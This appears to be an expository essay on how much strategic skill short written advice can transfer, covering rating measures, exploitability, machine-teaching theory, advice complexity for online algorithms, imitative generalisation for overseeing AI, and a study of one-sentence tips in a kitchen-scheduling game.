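# How much strategic skill short natural-language advice can carry

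## What it means to put skill into a short text, and how the gain is measured

Strategic advice is an attempt to pass on skill in words. For example, a strong chess player may write one page of advice for a weak player, who keeps it beside the board while playing. How much stronger does the weak player become? The same question applies when the strong player is a chess program or a trained neural network, and when the weak player is a language model, a program that reads and writes text.

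Coaches, and more recently employers, want to know how much skill short advice can carry. Programs now play chess and Go far better than any person, and people would like to learn from them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved by adopting the unconventional moves of superhuman programs. For the workplace, *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) gives the example of experienced physicians who have learned to order laboratory tests early so that the results don't delay the visit. A colleague can pass that rule on in one sentence, but a doctor who works alone in a rural hospital may take a long time to discover it.

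The question also matters to people who supervise AI systems. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a future model that might write a million lines of code that no human checker can judge. Researchers call the general task scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues define as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). One partial remedy is for the system to teach. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that language models should explain what they know in a way that fits what each listener already understands, so that people do not fall ever further behind. They concede that this relies on a cooperative model. *Keeping an Eye on AI*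 (2026) raises the related concern that people who rely on AI systems may lose the expertise they need to oversee them.

### Strategies, teachers and readers

A strategy, which computer scientists call a policy, is a rule that determines what a player does in every situation they may meet. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) defines a complete chess strategy as a mapping from board positions to moves, and a partial strategy as one that covers only some positions. The complete mapping exists only implicitly, in the habits of a good player or in a program that produces a move for any position.

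The teacher is the person, program, computed table or trained model that gives the advice. A chess engine such as Stockfish relies on search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies. A ply is one move by one player. A tablebase is a computed table that gives the best move for every position of a chess endgame, so its user doesn't need to search. The reader is the weaker player, human or machine, who receives the advice and must act on it. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task or game, and researchers usually score a strategy by its average result over many rollouts.

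The advice budget is the maximum length of the advice, measured in words, tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so naming one of 32 equally likely moves takes five bits.

### Where skill can go missing

Skill can be lost when the teacher cannot state it, the text is too short to contain it, or the reader cannot apply it.

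Stockfish supplies a best move and an evaluation but no reasons, so someone else has to explain the move. Human experts have a milder form of this problem. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports a series of studies, with 8,693 adults, on whether the best performers give the best advice. In one of these studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds of a word-making game and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, read either a random adviser's text or nothing, and played five more. The advice helped, but texts by the best performers helped no more, on average, than texts by the others. The best performers had written more suggestions, and readers mistook the larger number for better advice.

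Levari and colleagues suggest that skill is lost on the teacher's side because practice makes the basics so automatic that an expert forgets to mention them, and because many good players explain badly. On the reader's side, they suggest that a long list of tips may be more than anyone can use. A one-minute word game is very different from chess, though, and The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that readers with more time might have benefited from the longer advice.

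A short text cannot hold a complete strategy, even if the teacher could put all of it into words. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so preparing the reader for every possible reply over the opponent's next three moves takes instructions for some 44,000 positions. At five bits each, these instructions come to about 220,000 bits, roughly nine times what a page of 3,000 characters holds in ordinary eight-bit code. This estimate treats the positions as unrelated. In practice many of them call for the same kind of move, and short advice can work only because of that regularity. Cui and colleagues name two competing demands: a description should be faithful, so that the reader can select the intended move, and compact, because a strategy is too large to describe in full.

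Bastani and colleagues distinguish complying with a tip from fitting it into the decisions around it. A reader can comply perfectly and still do worse than before, because the recommended action leads to situations the reader handles badly. For example, a chess beginner who follows the advice to attack the king may bring the queen out early and lose it.

The value of a text depends on who reads it. Cui and colleagues note that their scores measure a description's value for a given class of players and cannot rank descriptions absolutely. Readers differ in kind as well as in strength. In *Language and Experience* (2025), machine readers used written advice more reliably than human readers did.

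### Measures of playing strength

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of games a player wins against a chosen opponent, but it is noisy. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), on a program for a digital card game, gives an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way after 1,000 games. By the same arithmetic, the uncertainty after 100 games is about ten points either way, so a small study will miss all but large effects.

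A win rate also means little unless one knows the opponent. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, deal with this by placing all players on one scale, where only differences count. In the standard formula, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a player with a lead of *D* points has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 100 points gives .64 and a lead of 400 points .91. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has .64 and .92. After a game, the rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, times a factor that is 20 for most established players below 2400. Beating somebody rated 100 points higher thus earns 20 × (1 − .36), or about 13 points. Real games follow the table only loosely. In 836 games between players exactly 400 points apart, which ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*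 examines, the stronger side scored 88.2%.

Ratings from one group of players transfer poorly to another. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of unchanged programs shifted significantly depending on which other programs were in the comparison. Draws also shrink rating differences. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that corresponds to a rating difference of only about 60 points.

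Some experiments stop after a few moves, long before anyone has won, and an engine then judges the final position. Engines do this in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Lichess, an online chess site, converts centipawns (*cp*) into a winning chance with a curve based on games among players rated 2300:

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × *cp*)).

An advantage of 100 centipawns converts to a 59% winning chance, and one of 300 to 75%. The conversion is useful because the effect of a centipawn on the winning chance depends on the position. A mistake of 300 centipawns in a level position lowers the winning chance by 25 percentage points, while the same mistake by a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead lowers it by fewer than five. On Stockfish's own scale, a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning when the engine plays an equally strong opponent, and an evaluation of zero means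 an almost certain draw. Winning chances depend on who is playing, so figures from different curves can't be compared directly.

All of these measures can miss a player who does well against the usual opponent and collapses against an unusual one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which have merely latched on to those opponents' flaws. Exploitability addresses this. It is how much a strategy loses against the opponent best suited to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the shortfall

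δ(π) = *v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π)),

where π is the strategy, *b*(π) its worst-case opponent and *v*\* the score that perfect play guarantees, and they average this over the players. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, somebody who always plays Rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, and loses every game to one who always plays Paper. Choosing at random has an exploitability of zero.

Cui and colleagues show how easily such a hole goes unnoticed in written advice. One example is a set of rules for the second player in tic-tac-toe: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, otherwise a corner, otherwise a side. These rules secure a draw against an opponent who opens in the centre, but they can lose to one who opens in a corner. The reader takes the centre, the opponent takes the opposite corner, and the rules send the reader to a third corner. The opponent then has to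 block there, which creates two threats at once, and the reader can stop only one.

In large games nobody can compute the worst-case opponent exactly, so researchers train a program to approximate it. Its results give a lower bound on how badly a player can be beaten, since a better opponent might do more damage. These results can differ drastically from ordinary ratings. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, took the highest-rated program for competitive Pokémon battles from each of four training conditions and trained an opponent against it. All four ended up losing about 100% of their games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* describes two closely matched programs whose results differed by 28 points against a learner trained to beat them, though each was tested in only a single run.

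Exploitability is a limited measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the worst-case opponent beats both every time. They propose also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it finds the weakness.

### Gap closed

A gain of ten points is modest for a reader who had fifty to gain and large for one who had twelve. Gap closed puts the gain in proportion:

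gap closed = (score with advice − unaided score) / (best possible score − unaided score).

Suppose a reader scores 40% against a fixed opponent without advice and 55% with a page of advice, while perfect play would score 90%. The page has gained the reader 15 of a possible 50 points, closing 30% of the gap. A negative value would mean the advice lowered the reader's score.

Other fields use the same fraction under other names. In physics education it is called the normalized gain. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class whose test score rises from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19 points out of a possible 56, or 0.34. Burns and colleagues call it "performance gap recovered", although in their experiments a strong model learns from a weak one.

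In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared the fraction with Cohen's *d* on test scores from 4,551 students and found that the fraction was biased in favour of groups with high initial scores. Suppose a second invented reader goes from 80% to 85%, with the same ceiling of 90%. That closes half the gap, although the first reader gained three times as many points. Cohen's *d* divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. If the two readers stand for two groups whose scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points, *d* is 0.75 for the weaker group and 0.25 for the stronger one.

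The share of the gap closed also depends on the scale. By FIDE's table, scores of 40%, 55% and 90% correspond to ratings 72 points below the opponent, 36 above and 366 above. In Elo points, the first reader has gained 108 of a possible 438, so the same play closes 25% of the gap instead of the 30% measured in scores. The ceiling is also often an estimate. Cui and colleagues use an engine's play as the ceiling, and report the gain over unaided play and the remaining distance to the engine separately. This is good practice because it shows what went into the fraction.

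### Kinds and forms of advice

Advice for a single position is much easier to give than reusable advice, which should help in many situations. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024) asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games and let them revise their answers after outside advice. Such advice can improve a player's answer for one position without helping with the next. Closing much of the gap on single positions is therefore weak evidence that the advice puts general skill into words.

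A reader may follow a rule without learning anything that lasts once the rule is gone. An experimenter can test for this by removing the text, or changing the game so that the rule no longer fits, and measuring performance again. Bastani and colleagues saw signs that their participants went beyond the literal content of a tip as they gained experience. A language model with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) keeps nothing from the advice once it is removed from the prompt.

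Advice comes in several forms, and they leave different work to the reader.

| Form | Example | Work left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | Order tests early | Seeing when the rule applies and what else must change |
| Ordered list of goals | Win, block, centre, corner, side | Finding a move that achieves the highest available goal |
| Decision tree or table | A chart of card hands with an action in each cell | Finding the right branch or cell |
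| Cluster of similar situations | A group of positions that call for the same kind of move | Recognising a new member of the group |
| Worked example | A position together with the best move | Working out the general pattern |
| Prose plan | Trade queens, then bring the king to the centre | Turning the plan into moves and adapting it to the replies |

A reader needs almost no judgement to follow a decision table, but the table grows with the number of situations it covers. A rule of thumb stays short because it leaves nearly everything to the reader's judgement. Worked examples are harder to compare with these because their value depends on what the reader infers from them; theorists of teaching study how few examples can be enough. Advice about the same game can also take more than one form. In *TextAtari* (2025), researchers gave language models an excerpt from the game's manual in one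 condition and, in another, a sample of a trained program's play, consisting of every tenth situation and the action the program took there.

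## The shortest sufficient message in theory

A player who may meet *S* situations, with *A* possible actions in each, has *A*^*S* possible strategies. Specifying any one of them with a full table, with one entry per situation, takes *S* × log₂ *A* bits. A text of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2^*b* strategies, because there are only 2^*b* such texts. For 1,000 situations with two actions each, there are 2^1,000 strategies, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the full table.

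Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting spaces. He had people guess a text letter by letter, since an easily guessed letter carries little information. One hundred words run to about 550 characters, so they carry 330 to 715 bits, or 550 at one bit per character. With 550 bits, a message can settle 550 two-way choices, or name a move in 110 chess positions at five bits each. At the same rate, a 3,000-character page of ordinary English carries about 3,000 bits, so the 220,000 bits of chess instructions for the opponent's next three moves would fill more than 70 pages.

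Advice can be useful without being complete. Suppose the right actions in the 1,000 two-way situations follow no pattern at all, so that a reader who guesses gets half of them right. The simplest message names the right action in some situations and leaves the rest to guessing. Raising the reader to 60% right in this way takes 200 bits, and 90% takes 800. Information theory gives the lowest possible cost of getting a share *q* right as about

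*S* × (1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)) bits,

which comes to 29 bits for 60%, 189 for 75% and 531 for 90%. The first part of the gap is therefore much cheaper to close than the last. But to reach these figures the teacher and the reader must share an enormous numbered list of strategies beforehand, so that the message only has to give a number.

Real advice does better than this because real strategies have patterns. "Take the centre if it is free" fills in many entries of the table at once. It also helps if the reader already knows the pattern. A trained chess player can learn what to do in hundreds of positions from the four words "Play the Sicilian Defence", while a beginner learns almost nothing from them. The length of the shortest sufficient message therefore depends on the reader as well as the strategy. In a code fitted to the reader's expectations, a strategy to which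 the reader gives probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a one-in-a-thousand strategy takes about ten.

### Teaching with examples

Much of the theory concerns teachers who may only show examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs. They consider a concept, a rule that answers yes or no for every possible case. A strategy with two actions is a rule of this kind. The learner starts with a list *C* of rules that might be the right one, which they call a concept class. A teaching set for a rule *c* is a set of correctly labelled examples that fits *c* and no other rule in *C*. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest rule:

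td(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of (min size of a teaching set for *c*).

Suppose a card game ranks hands from 1 to 1,023, and the right strategy is to bet with every hand at or above some cut-off and fold the rest. There are 1,024 possible cut-offs, from 1 (always bet) to 1,024 (always fold). A learner who can ask about any hand starts in the middle, halves the range with each answer, and finds the cut-off after 10 questions. A teacher needs only two examples, the highest hand to fold and the lowest hand to bet, because only one cut-off fits both. One example is enough for either extreme cut-off. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison on a continuous scale, where placing a cut-off to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 well-chosen questions, or two examples from a teacher.

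Two examples, "fold 699, bet 700", carry the same information as ten yes-or-no answers or the rule "bet from 700 up". Each identifies one of 1,024 cut-offs, which takes 10 bits. A full table for this game takes 1,023 bits. The message can be a hundred times shorter only because the learner knew beforehand that the strategy was a cut-off.

Some simple strategies are very hard to teach by example. Suppose we replace the cut-offs with "always bet" and 1,023 other strategies, each of which folds a different hand and bets with the rest. The teacher can convey any of these others with one example, the hand it folds. To convey "always bet", the teacher must show all 1,023 hands, because each one rules out only one alternative. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this form to show that the teaching dimension can reach |*C*| − 1, the largest value possible. They also prove that in every such extreme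 case, removing one rule reduces the teaching dimension to one. This suggests teaching a neighbouring rule first and then listing the differences, as in "fold only hand 7; actually, bet with that one too". In English, the two words "always bet" convey the whole strategy.

Rules that combine several conditions are easier to teach. For a rule that requires *r* particular features out of *n*, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension found by Goldman and Kearns as min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1). Suppose a chess rule recommends an attack when the enemy king is exposed and one's own queen is active, and the learner tracks 20 features of the position. The teacher shows two positions that call for an attack and share only these two features, then two where the attack is wrong, one lacking only the exposed king and the other only the active queen. Four examples would still be enough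 if the learner tracked 200 features.

Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. For infinite classes, Caro (2021) proves in *Undecidability of Learnability* that no algorithm can even decide in every case whether finitely many examples are enough.

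But a player does not always need to identify the teacher's strategy. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) studies learners who must produce valid sentences of an unknown language but need not identify it. For any finite collection of languages, a teaching set of at most one example is enough, although infinite collections can require any number. By analogy, a player who needs one good move in each position may not need a full account of how the teacher plays.

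### When the learner knows there is a teacher

Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every learner who accepts only rules that fit those examples. They do this to exclude collusion, which would make the problem trivial. If the teacher and learner had numbered the strategies and the hands beforehand, the teacher could show hand 12 to mean strategy 12, regardless of the right action with that hand.

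*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) shows how much a learner can gain without such a code, just by assuming that the teacher is trying to help. In the card game with exceptions, a learner who sees one hand to bet can reason that if there were an exception, a helpful teacher would have shown it. The learner concludes "always bet" from one example instead of 1,023.

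Their recursive teaching dimension formalizes this reasoning by removing strategies in rounds. Each round removes the strategies that are easiest to teach among those that remain and records their teaching sets, until no strategies are left. The dimension is the size of the largest teaching set recorded. In the card game, the first round removes the exceptions, which need one example each. "Always bet" is then the only strategy left and needs no examples, so the dimension is one.

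Rules that combine several conditions also need fewer examples. Zilles and colleagues describe each case by four yes-or-no features and show the learner two positive examples, 0100 and 0111. Most people would guess that the rule requires the first feature to be absent and the second to be present, because a helpful teacher would have varied any feature that didn't matter. Two examples are enough for any rule of this type, however many features there are, while the strict definition requires four even in this small case.

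*On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (Håvardstun, Kratochvíl and colleagues, 2024) lists several other models that theorists have proposed. In one, which resembles an efficient code, the teacher goes through the possible example sets from smallest to largest and assigns each to the simplest rule that fits it and has no example set yet. Simple rules thus get short messages, and a rule needs a long message only if many other rules have already taken the short ones.

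None of these models covers written advice, because a language is a code that teacher and reader have agreed on beforehand. The ban on collusion makes sense for a theory of examples, but it also excludes the prior agreement that makes words efficient. Teaching dimensions are therefore of little use for estimating the length of the shortest text, and are more useful for judging the worked examples within it.

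### Teaching as an optimisation problem

In practice a teacher may accept an imperfect result in return for a shorter lesson. Zhu and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

minimise Risk(*m*) + *η* × Cost(*D*), where *m* = Learner(*D*).

Here *D* is the teaching material, *m* is what the learner makes of it, and *η* sets how heavily length is penalised. The learner solves the inner problem of finding a rule that fits *D*. The teacher solves the outer problem by trying different materials and predicting what the learner would conclude from each. In a variant closer to an advice budget, the teacher minimises the risk while keeping the length below a fixed limit. *D* can also be a text, so choosing a one-sentence tip, as Bastani and colleagues do, is a problem of this kind.

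The same material can teach different things to different learners. Zhu and colleagues describe learners estimating the slope of a line through zero. A learner who fits the data directly needs only one point on the line. A more cautious learner shrinks every estimate towards zero, using the formula *xy* / (*x*² + *λ*), where *λ* is the degree of caution. If the true slope is 2 and *λ* is 0.5, this learner estimates a slope of 1.33 from the correct point (1, 2). To teach the true slope, the teacher has to exaggerate and show the point (1, 3). A coach who tells a timid player to attack at every opportunity may be doing something similar, and a bold player who overhears the advice will be misled. If the teacher doesn't know *λ*, no finite set of examples is certain to teach the slope exactly, although the teacher can test the learner between examples and adjust.

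*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) shows how much the number of examples needed can depend on the learner. On a continuous scale, a learner that keeps every cut-off consistent with the examples can never narrow them down to one, so its teaching dimension is infinite. A support vector machine, a standard learning program that puts the boundary midway between the nearest examples on either side, needs only two examples.

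Length is also only one kind of teaching effort. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) describes a teacher who minimises the learner's remaining error plus the effort of teaching, which can include anything that makes the material hard to absorb. In one example, the learner has to learn a cut-off but struggles to tell similar items apart. If two examples a distance *ε* apart take effort *c*/*ε*, the best distance is *c*. The teacher then leaves some uncertainty about the cut-off, because more precise examples would be too hard to distinguish. In another case, each example takes so much effort that it is best not to teach at all. It may also be best to leave out a tip that a player has to think about while the clock is running.

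### Counting bits instead of examples

A teaching dimension of one can be misleading, because the single example may be enormous. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, mention a rule that gives the same very long output for every input. One example may identify it, but that example contains the whole output. They therefore measure the total length of the examples in bits:

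TS(*c*) = min {length of *D* in bits : Learner(*D*) = *c*}.

Their learner goes through all computer programs from the shortest up and adopts the first one that reproduces the examples within a time limit. The teacher has to choose examples that rule out every shorter program that behaves differently. One program in their experiments moves the first symbol of a string to the end, turning 0100 into 1000. This example alone doesn't teach the program, because a shorter one that drops the first symbol and always adds a 0 to the end also fits. With a second example, in which 10010 becomes 00101, no shorter program fits both.

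Telle and colleagues tried this with a language of seven instructions. They generated every set of examples with up to seven symbols and discarded the contradictory and trivial ones, which left 17,252. From these the learner found 5,062 different programs. The smallest teaching set was a single example for only 663 of the programs, two examples for 2,563, three for 1,689 and four for 147. In a second run the teacher could give only one example, of up to nine symbols. When the example's input was short, the learner usually ended up with a program that just hard-coded the output. A reader given a single worked example may likewise copy the move without seeing the reason for it.

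The teaching sets were usually smaller than the programs they identified. In one case, four symbols of examples identified a program of seven instructions. This is possible because the learner's preference for short programs supplies the missing information. The counting bound still holds, since 17,252 sets of examples can identify at most 17,252 programs. The finding is also partly due to the experiment's design, because a search through small sets of examples can only find programs that small sets identify.

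Earlier lessons can make later ones shorter. *Conditional Teaching Size* (Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) extends the measure to learners who can reuse concepts they have already acquired. A chess book relies on this kind of reuse when it defines a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, and then uses the word throughout. If the definition takes 40 words and each use saves eight, the savings equal the length of the definition after five uses. A single page of advice may never use the term that often. New vocabulary can also do harm, because it gives the learner short descriptions of more wrong strategies, which the teacher then has to rule out.

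### Advice about an unknown future

Computer scientists also measure advice in bits for online algorithms, which are programs that must act before they have seen the whole problem. An online algorithm's advice complexity is the number of bits it would need from someone who knows the future to reach a given level of performance.

The standard illustration is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 per day and buying them costs *B*, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. The fixed plan with the best worst case is to rent for *B* − 1 days and buy on day *B*. In the worst case, the season ends that same day, and the skier has paid 2*B* − 1 instead of the *B* it would have cost to buy at the start. The ratio is 2 − 1/*B*, or 1.9 when *B* = 10. Buying earlier has a worse worst case because the season may end right after the purchase, when renting would have been much cheaper. Buying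 later adds unnecessary rent.

One bit of advice is enough for the skier to choose optimally. The adviser tells the skier whether the season will last at least *B* days. If it will, the skier buys on the first day, and otherwise rents throughout. This lowers the competitive ratio from 2 − 1/*B* to 1. Sending the exact length of the season would take more bits and would not improve the decision.

Ski rental shows how valuable a well-chosen bit can be, but the bit covers only one season, so the skier needs another one next year. The fixed plan is reusable advice that fits into a sentence and guarantees a ratio below 2 in every season.

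The bit may also be wrong. When *B* = 10, a skier who buys at once and skis for a single day pays ten times the optimum, and one who never buys faces a cost that grows without limit as the season lengthens. The skier can limit these losses by trusting the advice only partly, which gives up some of the benefit when the advice is right. For example, the skier could buy on day 5 if the adviser predicts a long season and on day 20 if the adviser predicts a short one. The skier then pays at most 1.4 times the optimum when the advice is right and at most 2.9 times when it is wrong.

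Against an opponent who adapts, this kind of protection is harder to get. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that two players repeat many times. The opponent uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average payoff in the long run is about as high as the best single action would have earned in hindsight. The other player wants to find the Stackelberg strategy, the one that earns the most when the opponent responds to it as well as possible. The advice is either a simulator that predicts the opponent's behaviour or an estimate of the opponent's payoffs.

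Some measures rate advice by how much a player earns from following it. One defines the distance between two pieces of advice as the difference in the player's earnings when the real opponent responds to the Stackelberg strategy each recommends. An estimate that gets many payoffs wrong can still count as perfect if it leads to a strategy that earns as much as the one based on the correct payoffs. Gap closed also measures a text by the earnings it leads to.

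Against some no-regret algorithms, a player without advice needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Handina and colleagues prove that, in a large set of games, sufficiently accurate advice reduces this to a polynomial number. But they also prove that a player who relies on predicted payoffs cannot, in general, have both near-Stackelberg earnings when the prediction is good and the ordinary no-regret guarantee when it is bad. The player can still have a weaker guarantee of doing no worse than in some of the game's equilibria. The theorems assume that the best strategy is unique and that none of the opponent's relevant responses is confined to a tiny range of the player's strategies.

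### Choosing instructions by their effect on people

Imitative generalisation is a proposal for finding the best text by search, and it puts human readers inside the calculation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, introduced the idea as "learning the prior", and Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version. Given a set of questions *x* with known answers *y*, one looks for the text *z* that maximises

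log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term is how plausible people find the text before they see the data. The second adds up, over all the questions, how much probability people give to the right answer when they take the text as true. People can't judge every candidate text, so two models learn to imitate their judgements, and the search uses these models. People then use the selected text to answer a sample of new questions. A final model learns to imitate their answers and answers the rest.

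In Barnes's dog-breed example, all the huskies in the labelled photographs stand on snow, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "if the lower half of the picture is white, it is a husky" fit the labelled photographs equally well. An ordinary neural network may well learn the second. People find the first far more plausible, so it gets the higher score.

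With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits, and an example with 100 equally common breeds shows how the formula penalises length. A person with no instructions gives the right label a probability of 1/100, a loss of 6.6 bits per photograph. Adding the line "photograph 4,512 shows a husky" saves these 6.6 bits, but people who had not seen the label would also give that line a probability of only 1/100, so the plausibility term falls by the same amount and nothing is gained. A general description of huskies may lower the plausibility term by 30 bits and save nearly 6.6 bits on each husky, which gives a net gain by the fifth husky. Each additional claim must improve the answers enough to make up for any lost plausibility, because a text is never more plausible than its least plausible claim. The formula can still favour an implausible instruction if it improves enough answers. With a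 set of positions and their best moves in place of the photographs and labels, the formula would select a page of strategic advice. Prompt optimisers, which search for instructions to a language model, usually score only the results.

The proposal is meant to help people supervise AI systems that have knowledge they lack. Barnes points out that an overseer without that knowledge may approve a plan that looks good but turns out badly. Training the system to answer questions doesn't solve this, because people can only check answers to questions they understand. On other questions, the system may learn to give the answer a person would have given, even when it could give a better one. Imitative generalisation would put the system's knowledge into a form people can use, and people would then apply it to new questions. The models would only have to imitate people on kinds of questions already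 covered in training. Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

The best text may be far too long to read. Christiano's original description allowed for either a few pages of background material or an entire library. Barnes hopes AI assistants could find the relevant passages, or debate a question in front of a human judge while citing them. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of the idea, expects these methods to work better for using the text than for judging it. A single prediction may depend on only a small part of a library, but the plausibility term applies to the whole library, and a person who has read only short extracts can hardly rate how plausible the whole is.

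Some knowledge may not fit into words at all. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to recognise dogs from written instructions, which would have to explain, pixel by pixel, how to calculate where the edges are. *z* could instead be a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect, so that the person can use the dog-ear detector without knowing how it works. The notes would have to be true, but tests on the original photographs wouldn't reveal that a detector labelled "husky" actually detects snow. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano later abandoned the idea of a huge text that another model reads out in parts, and came to expect that *z* would have to mirror the structure of the network itself. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thought *z* would likely end up being the network's weights. If they are right, the best *z* for such knowledge isn't a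 text, and a short written version will omit part of the skill.

### What the theories assume about readers

The strict teaching models assume a learner who remembers every example, applies each one without error and starts with the right strategy among the candidates. The optimisation models usually also assume that the teacher knows how the learner will react to any material, which Zhu admits is a strong assumption. A coach who writes for unknown readers doesn't know whether any of this holds. Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) also note in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* that the mathematics relies on rational teachers and learners, and that people don't always teach optimally. Imitative generalisation assumes less about its readers, since it scores a text by what people actually do with it. It still needs models that imitate those people accurately, and people whose sense of what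 is plausible can be trusted.

For games like chess, the most unrealistic assumption is that a reader who has identified a strategy can also carry it out. The rules of chess already determine perfect play, which can be described completely in fewer than 20 words: "Look at every possible continuation to the end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result." No person or computer can follow this instruction. The counting bound is not an obstacle, because the description is very short, but the reader doesn't have time to do the calculation. Telle and colleagues partly allow for this with a time limit that excludes programs that run too long. A human chess player has only a few minutes per move, so useful advice has to replace most of the calculation with something quicker.

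Readers also make mistakes when applying advice they understand. If a procedure has ten steps and the reader carries out each one correctly 95% of the time, all ten go right in only 60% of attempts. With three steps, the figure is 86%. A teacher may therefore do better to give a rougher three-step rule, even when there is room for all ten steps.

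## One-sentence tips in a kitchen-scheduling game

Bastani and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2026) tested how much a single sentence of advice helps people who then have to make a dozen connected decisions. They used a computer to choose the sentence and tested it on more than 2,300 online players.

### The game

The player manages a virtual kitchen that has to serve four burgers. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the player decides which worker does each job and when. The workers need different numbers of time steps:

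| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

At first players see only the median time for each job, and they discover a worker's own speed by assigning the job. The best possible result is 20 steps with all three workers, or 34 after the chef has left. (The times in the table would allow faster finishes, so the game must count some other steps as well, perhaps for handing out the jobs.)

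The game is hard because the worker who is free is often the wrong one for the job. If the server is idle and the only job available is cooking, the player can either have the server cook, very slowly, or wait for something to plate. The server should wait if the chef is present, but otherwise should cook two of the four burgers. Cooking two takes the server 24 steps, but if the server cooked only one, the sous-chef would need 24 steps to cook the other three. When each cooks two, the sous-chef has time to chop three burgers and plate two.

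### How the computer chooses a tip

A tip is a rule of the form "if condition *ψ* holds, take action *a*". A player who adopts it takes action *a* whenever *ψ* holds and otherwise plays as before. The best tip is the one that most improves the player's performance when combined with their existing habits. A flowchart drawn from a computed strategy, by contrast, has to work without those habits.

Testing every candidate tip on people would be expensive, so Bastani and colleagues use recordings of people who played without advice to estimate how much each tip would help. The computer first learns a value *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, which is the total reward for taking *a* and then playing perfectly. Since the player loses one point per step, *Q*\* is minus the number of steps remaining. *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best action, so *V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)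 is the number of steps that action *a* wastes.

The waste in a whole game adds up to the player's distance from perfect play:

*J*(π\*) − *J*(π) = average of Σ [*V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, π(*s*))] over games played with π.

Here *J* is a strategy's average total reward, π is the player's strategy, and π\* is the optimal strategy. If a player finishes in 24 steps when the optimal strategy takes 20, the player wasted four steps in total across all decisions.

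To evaluate a tip, one can apply this formula to the player with and without the tip and subtract. But the sum for the player with the tip runs over situations that nobody has recorded, because the tip may lead the player somewhere new. Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that players reach roughly the same situations either way. The *V*\* terms then cancel, which leaves

estimated gain = average of Σ [*Q*\*(*s*, action with the tip) − *Q*\*(*s*, action recorded)].

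The recorded actions are the same for every candidate, so the computer only has to find the tip that gives the highest total *Q*\*.

Suppose a recorded player has the chef plate a burger, after which the best possible finish is 26 steps. If the chef had waited for the server instead, the best possible finish would have been 22. The tip "Chef should never plate" scores four steps for that moment. A tip scores nothing for changing a choice between two equally good jobs, however often that choice comes up.

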